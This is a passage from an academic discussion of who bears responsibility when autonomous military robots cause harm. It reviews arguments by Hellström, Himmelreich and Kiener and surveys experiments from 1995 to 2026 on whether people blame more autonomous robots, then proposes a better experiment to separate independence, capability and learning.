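Hellström compared robots to small children to suggest that humans and robots could share responsibility. Simpson and Müller use a similar comparison to put the responsibility on humans. Someone who lets a learner drive a car alone is negligent and responsible for the result. The same goes for people who arm child soldiers and, they argue, for those who deploy a robot that is nearly but not fully able to make its own moral decisions.

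Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, also defends the responsibility of commanders. He lists Hellström among those who think the commander may be responsible and, in a note, among those who think the weapon may be. Both listings are fair, because Hellström expected the commander and the weapon to share responsibility. But Himmelreich observes that autonomous power plays no role in other discussions of responsibility, and he bases his own argument on control.

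On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen given a certain order and would not happen without the order. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not control that bombing, since the same order could easily have led to a patrol without one, but did control whether people in the region faced the risk of such a bombing. As long as the commander could have decided not to use the drone, the decision to activate it keeps a human responsible, even though the drone chose the target.

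Matthias had denied that statistics about a machine could close the gap. Himmelreich gives a good reason to think they can close it at least partly, but his argument is more convincing about the risk a commander imposes than about the deaths that result. Two commanders who give the same order impose the same risk, even if only one of the drones kills anyone. Himmelreich allows that being responsible may sometimes mean having to explain what happened, and perhaps apologise, without deserving blame.

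Kiener builds a theory on this weaker kind of responsibility in *AI and Responsibility* (2024). He discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck, and Kiener thinks he owes the parents an explanation. On his theory, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything they should have. When a self-driving vehicle kills someone, the people answerable could include programmers, testers, the officials who checked the software and the person using the vehicle. Kiener concludes that too many people are responsible rather than too few, and that the difficulty is dealing with them all in practice.

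This gives Hellström's idea of shared responsibility some content that the traffic comparison lacked. The relatives of a dead civilian could demand an explanation from everyone who was answerable, which is part of what Sparrow thought they were entitled to. Answerability would not provide a defendant for a war crimes trial, because people can be answerable in Kiener's sense without having done anything wrong. If the deflationist view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) is correct, however, someone will often be to blame as well as answerable.

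### A moral framework for lethal robots

Hellström thought robot designers should not wait until the question of responsibility was settled. He thought people should judge a robot's moral behaviour like any other aspect of its performance. Just as a vacuum cleaner should remove dust without ruining the furniture, a battlefield robot should, in his view, do its job in an ethically acceptable way. He wrote that it would be "highly immoral" to develop robots that can make life-and-death decisions without some kind of moral framework, even if the first frameworks were primitive.

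Hellström saw the laws of war as a natural starting point, especially the rule that only combatants are legitimate targets. But a robot has to recognise combatants to follow this rule, and he thought this would take major breakthroughs in artificial intelligence. In the popular article, he gives the example of an armed boy in civilian clothes, who is a dilemma even for a human soldier. He also thought people would expect more of robots than of soldiers. A frightened soldier may have an excuse for shooting first, whereas a robot can reasonably be required to put itself at greater risk.

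Armies could avoid some of these difficulties by using robots only where moral decisions are simple. Phalanx has a closed firing zone, or "kill box", and SGR-1 guards a fenced border area that no one may enter. Hellström expected this approach to have limited value for robots that move freely and meet unforeseen situations. Another safeguard is to require a person to approve each attack, but he noted that the US Air Force's long-term goal was for people only to monitor attacks. The Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia seems to have had neither safeguard.

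Hellström does not discuss how learning makes a robot's moral framework harder to guarantee. If experience can change the robot's moral rules, the manufacturer cannot promise that it will still follow the original rules a year later. But if the rules are fixed, blame cannot improve them, and Hellström loses part of his reason for punishing the robot.

Hellström also predicted that the laws of war would eventually include specific requirements for how autonomous robots behave, and in the popular article he called it "highly likely" that future international conventions would contain guidelines for robots. When Simpson and Müller wrote their paper, states were already discussing a possible ban under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their paper cites the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines as evidence that countries can agree to give up a weapon. But in 2026, after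 the attack in Zaporizhzhia, Castellanos-Jankiewicz was still calling for new rules, and his proposals did not include requirements for the robots themselves.

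## Experiments on whether people blame more autonomous robots, 1995 to 2026

Hellström predicted that people will become more inclined to hold a robot responsible as its autonomous power increases. This is a claim about how people behave, so researchers can test it without deciding whether any robot deserves blame. His paper contains no experiment, but it cites several earlier ones, which support the prediction less than his summary suggests.

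### The studies Hellström cited

Friedman and Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students at a California university for *It's the Computer's Fault* (1995), spending an hour and a half with each. They asked about a computer error that exposes a cancer patient to too much radiation and another that leads a company to reject a qualified job applicant. Six of the students (about 21%) consistently blamed the computer.

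Hellström reports this percentage but omits a comparison directly relevant to his proposition. Friedman and Millett described each system in three versions: it ran without human involvement, a low-ranking person such as a hospital orderly operated it, or an expert such as the attending physician oversaw it. They found no significant difference between the versions in how the students blamed the computer. So few students blamed it at all that Friedman and Millett could easily have missed a real effect. The result therefore neither supports Hellström's proposition nor counts heavily against it.

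Some of the students who blamed the computer may have meant that it was a cause of the harm rather than that it had done wrong. Nearly all the reasons students gave for blaming it (96%) were that it had played a part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, they mostly said that those people had failed to do their jobs reasonably well.

Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, had 292 students each work with a partner called Chip to collect parts for an assembly team. Chip was a man, a robot with a face and clothes, or the same robot in a silver box. A hidden operator steered the robot and spoke for it, though most students believed it was acting on its own. Every pair then received the same mixed scores, however well they had done, so that the students had some failures to explain.

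Students felt less responsible for the task when they worked with the human-like robot (4.64 on a seven-point scale) than with the machine-like one (5.02). Hellström reports this correctly and takes it as a sign that a robot's appearance affects how people assign responsibility. But the students did not blame the human-like robot significantly more (3.39 against 3.30). A later paper, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, wrongly states that they did.

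The robot's rank affected blame more than its appearance did. Students read in their instructions that Chip was their subordinate, peer or supervisor. They blamed robot supervisors more (3.83) than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13), although Chip followed the same script every time. A job title can apparently increase blame without any change in what the robot can do. This poses a problem for Hellström's argument from the chain of command, in which he attributes the effect of rank to autonomous power.

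The study closest to Hellström's proposition is Kim and Hinds's *Who Should I Blame?* (2006). As he describes it, people worked with a delivery robot that, at one stage, either asked for confirmation or decided for itself whether to continue. They blamed the robot more when it decided for itself. Hellström writes that the blame was "in proportion to" the robot's autonomy, but an experiment with two levels of autonomy can show only that blame increased.

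Hellström also cites Kim and Hinds for the claim that people blame robots less if the robots explain their behaviour. This may be a misreading, because Kim and Hinds appear to have found that explanations reduced blame for the other people involved, not for the robot. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) mentions an observation that would fit this finding. When a hospital's delivery robot behaved inexplicably, nurses blamed their co-workers for having disturbed it. An explanation from the robot could clear the co-workers without changing the robot's own share of the blame. Explanations might then not help designers who follow Hellström's suggestion to use such findings to reduce unwanted blame on robots.

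Even without this problem, the experiment tests autonomy rather than autonomous power. The robot that decided for itself did the same job as the one that asked, and nothing suggests that it had more skills, so Kim and Hinds could not show whether people would also blame a robot more if it could do more things, understood its surroundings better or learned from experience.

### More autonomous and more capable machines

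People seem to distinguish between simple and sophisticated machines. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, 40 students spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which then misjudged their performance in a game and cost them a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would a person, but more accountable than they would a vending machine. This is the order Hellström would expect, although Robovie also looks more like a person than a vending machine does.

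In *Attributing Blame to Robots*, Furlough, Stokes and Gillan asked 164 people about errors involving a human and a robot, and varied the robot's autonomy. According to the summary in *Who is responsible?* (2025), participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as they blamed the surroundings, and an autonomous robot almost as much as they blamed the human. A North Carolina State University press release makes the stronger claim that people "usually blamed the robot" when it was autonomous and the human only monitored it. In both accounts, people blamed the robot more when it was autonomous, but the comparison doesn't show whether capability or learning would also increase blame. *Who is responsible?* also mentions an experiment with the opposite result, in which people assigned more responsibility to humans, computers and robots that seemed to have less agency.

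The effect of autonomy can also be very small. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020), Lima, Cha and colleagues surveyed 3,315 US residents about harm in medicine and war. Each participant read about a human, a robot or an AI program that was either "completely autonomous" or under human supervision. Participants held the autonomous agents more responsible and wanted to punish them more. But by a standard measure of effect size, autonomy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in responsibility ratings, while the kind of agent accounted for about 35%. On a scale from 0 to 3, machines averaged 1.48 for responsibility and humans averaged 2.34.

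*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) came closer to testing autonomous power as a whole. In one experiment, 282 people read about either a sophisticated or a simpler version of an armed humanoid robot called ABTAC. The versions differed in their sensors, their ability to recognise people and objects, their navigation and target tracking, and how closely a human oversaw them. Everyone then read that an officer had ordered an operator to deploy ABTAC in a raid to capture or kill a terrorist. The robot fired its machine gun in circumstances that were not fully clear, and a civilian girl later died of her wounds.

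Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more than the simpler one, with averages of 3.53 and 2.95 on a seven-point scale. This result is better evidence for Hellström than Kim and Hinds's because it covers several parts of his definition. But Dawtry and Callan changed the robot's capabilities and the human oversight together, so either could have increased the blame. Both averages were below the midpoint of the scale, so participants on the whole leaned towards denying that either robot was to blame.

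In two other experiments, with 145 and 143 people, Dawtry and Callan changed only what they called the device. In one story, a metal rod being moved by "an autonomous fabrication robot" or "a fabrication machine" impales the shoulder of a worker repairing a conveyor belt. Across 24 such accidents, the word "robot" increased blame by about 0.3 points, apparently because it made people attribute more agency, such as self-control, to the device. People may therefore respond to the autonomous power they imagine a robot has, which could differ a lot from its actual abilities. In the experiment that also asked about feelings, participants attributed almost none to robots or machines. They evidently did not apply Sparrow's condition that a robot must be able to suffer before people should blame it.

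### Blame for the people involved

Hellström expected soldiers and commanders to remain responsible alongside their robots, and Dawtry and Callan's military experiment supports this. Blame for the officer stayed at about 5.0 whichever version of ABTAC was involved, and blame for the operator went from 4.90 to 4.73, which was not a statistically significant change. Participants blamed both much more than the robot.

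When people blame an operator less, they can shift the blame to other people instead of the robot. Lima and colleagues found that participants held the supervisor less responsible when the machine was completely autonomous, but held others connected with it, such as its manufacturer, more responsible. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found a similar shift. Their participants blamed human soldiers more than people who had handed their duties over to robot soldiers. When the humans were less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that led to it, participants put more of the blame on the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

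In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) report three experiments with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to the harm. Participants blamed agents more for breaking a norm, and this effect was about the same for humans and machines. In the third experiment, greater blame for either the human or the machine went with less blame for the other. All the machines were autonomous, so the experiments do not show whether greater autonomy brings more blame.

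Their result may differ from Dawtry and Callan's because the humans had different roles. An officer who sends a robot into a raid has a duty to control it, and a better robot does not remove that duty. Someone who merely acts alongside a machine has no such duty and can more easily point to its mistake.

Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked people about a deliberate choice rather than an accident. In their story, launching a drone strike would prevent a terrorist attack but risk a child's life, while cancelling it would protect the child but risk the attack. The decision-maker was a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent. People blamed the pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the machines about equally for either choice, according to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. Perhaps they thought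 that a pilot who cancels a strike lets down the chain of command, and did not see the machines as part of it. If so, greater autonomous power would not be enough to make people judge a robot as they judge a soldier.

People can also blame a machine without trusting it with the job. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 200 people, on decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. Participants blamed AI and human agents about equally, but they gave the humans more responsibility for the task itself, such as protecting the defendant's rights. They therefore distinguished between blame and responsibility for a task, whereas Hellström's approach blurs the two.

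### Whether learning matters

Hellström thought the ability to learn would be decisive, but none of these researchers varied learning by itself. Lima and colleagues' survey about medicine and war provides some indirect evidence. On average, participants mildly agreed that punishing a machine would help it learn from its wrongful actions, but rejected the ideas that punishment would deter it or satisfy the desire for retribution.

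In the study by Lima and colleagues, people who thought a machine could learn from its wrongdoing were no more inclined to punish it. The correlation was −0.02, compared with 0.34 for deterrence and 0.28 for retribution. This counts against the idea that people want to punish machines to correct them, on which Hellström based his answer to Sparrow. But it is weak evidence against his prediction about learning, because the study did not compare a machine that learns with one that does not. People might still blame a learning robot more because it seems more like a person, or because its makers no longer control it.

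### A test that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary independence, range of action and learning separately. Each participant would read one of eight versions of a story in which the same military robot kills the same civilian. The robot would either need a person's approval for each attack or attack without it. It would either just patrol and shoot or also carry supplies, treat the wounded and clear mines. Its software would either stay fixed after leaving the factory or keep learning in the field. The robot's appearance, name and rank would have to stay the same, because labels and job titles can affect blame by themselves.

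The additional skills should have nothing to do with the death. If the more capable robot were also better at telling a soldier from a farmer with a spade, people might blame it more because it should have known better. That effect would be worth testing separately, since awareness is part of Hellström's definition.

People might blame a robot that learns more because it is harder to predict or because it can respond to criticism. An experiment could test this by having some participants read about a robot that learns only about terrain, like Matthias's Mars vehicle, and others about one that changes its behaviour when soldiers reprimand it. If learning increased blame only for the second robot, the reason would probably be that it can respond to blame, as Hellström suggested.

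Participants should rate the robot, operator, commander and maker on separate scales. If they had to divide 100 points instead, more blame for the robot would mean less for the humans. They should also rate how far the robot caused the death, so that researchers can separate cause from blame. Finally, they should rate whether the robot knew the risk. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021) proposes that people blame AI systems because they think these systems can have the mental states that make a person guilty.

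If Hellström is right, people should blame a robot more when it is more independent, has a wider range of action or can learn, and learning should have the largest effect. If only independence increases blame, the ordinary concept of autonomy is enough to explain the results. If these properties increase blame only among people who come to think that the robot knew the risk, autonomous power matters because it leads people to attribute a mind to the robot. If learning and a wider range of action increase blame for the maker but not the robot, people are treating a powerful robot as a dangerous product.

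Testing the claim that learning matters most would require a large sample. Dawtry and Callan's 282 participants gave them an 80% chance of detecting a difference about as big as the one they found between the two versions of ABTAC. If learning mattered more than independence by half that amount, researchers would need about eight times as many people, or more than 2,000, to have the same chance of detecting it.
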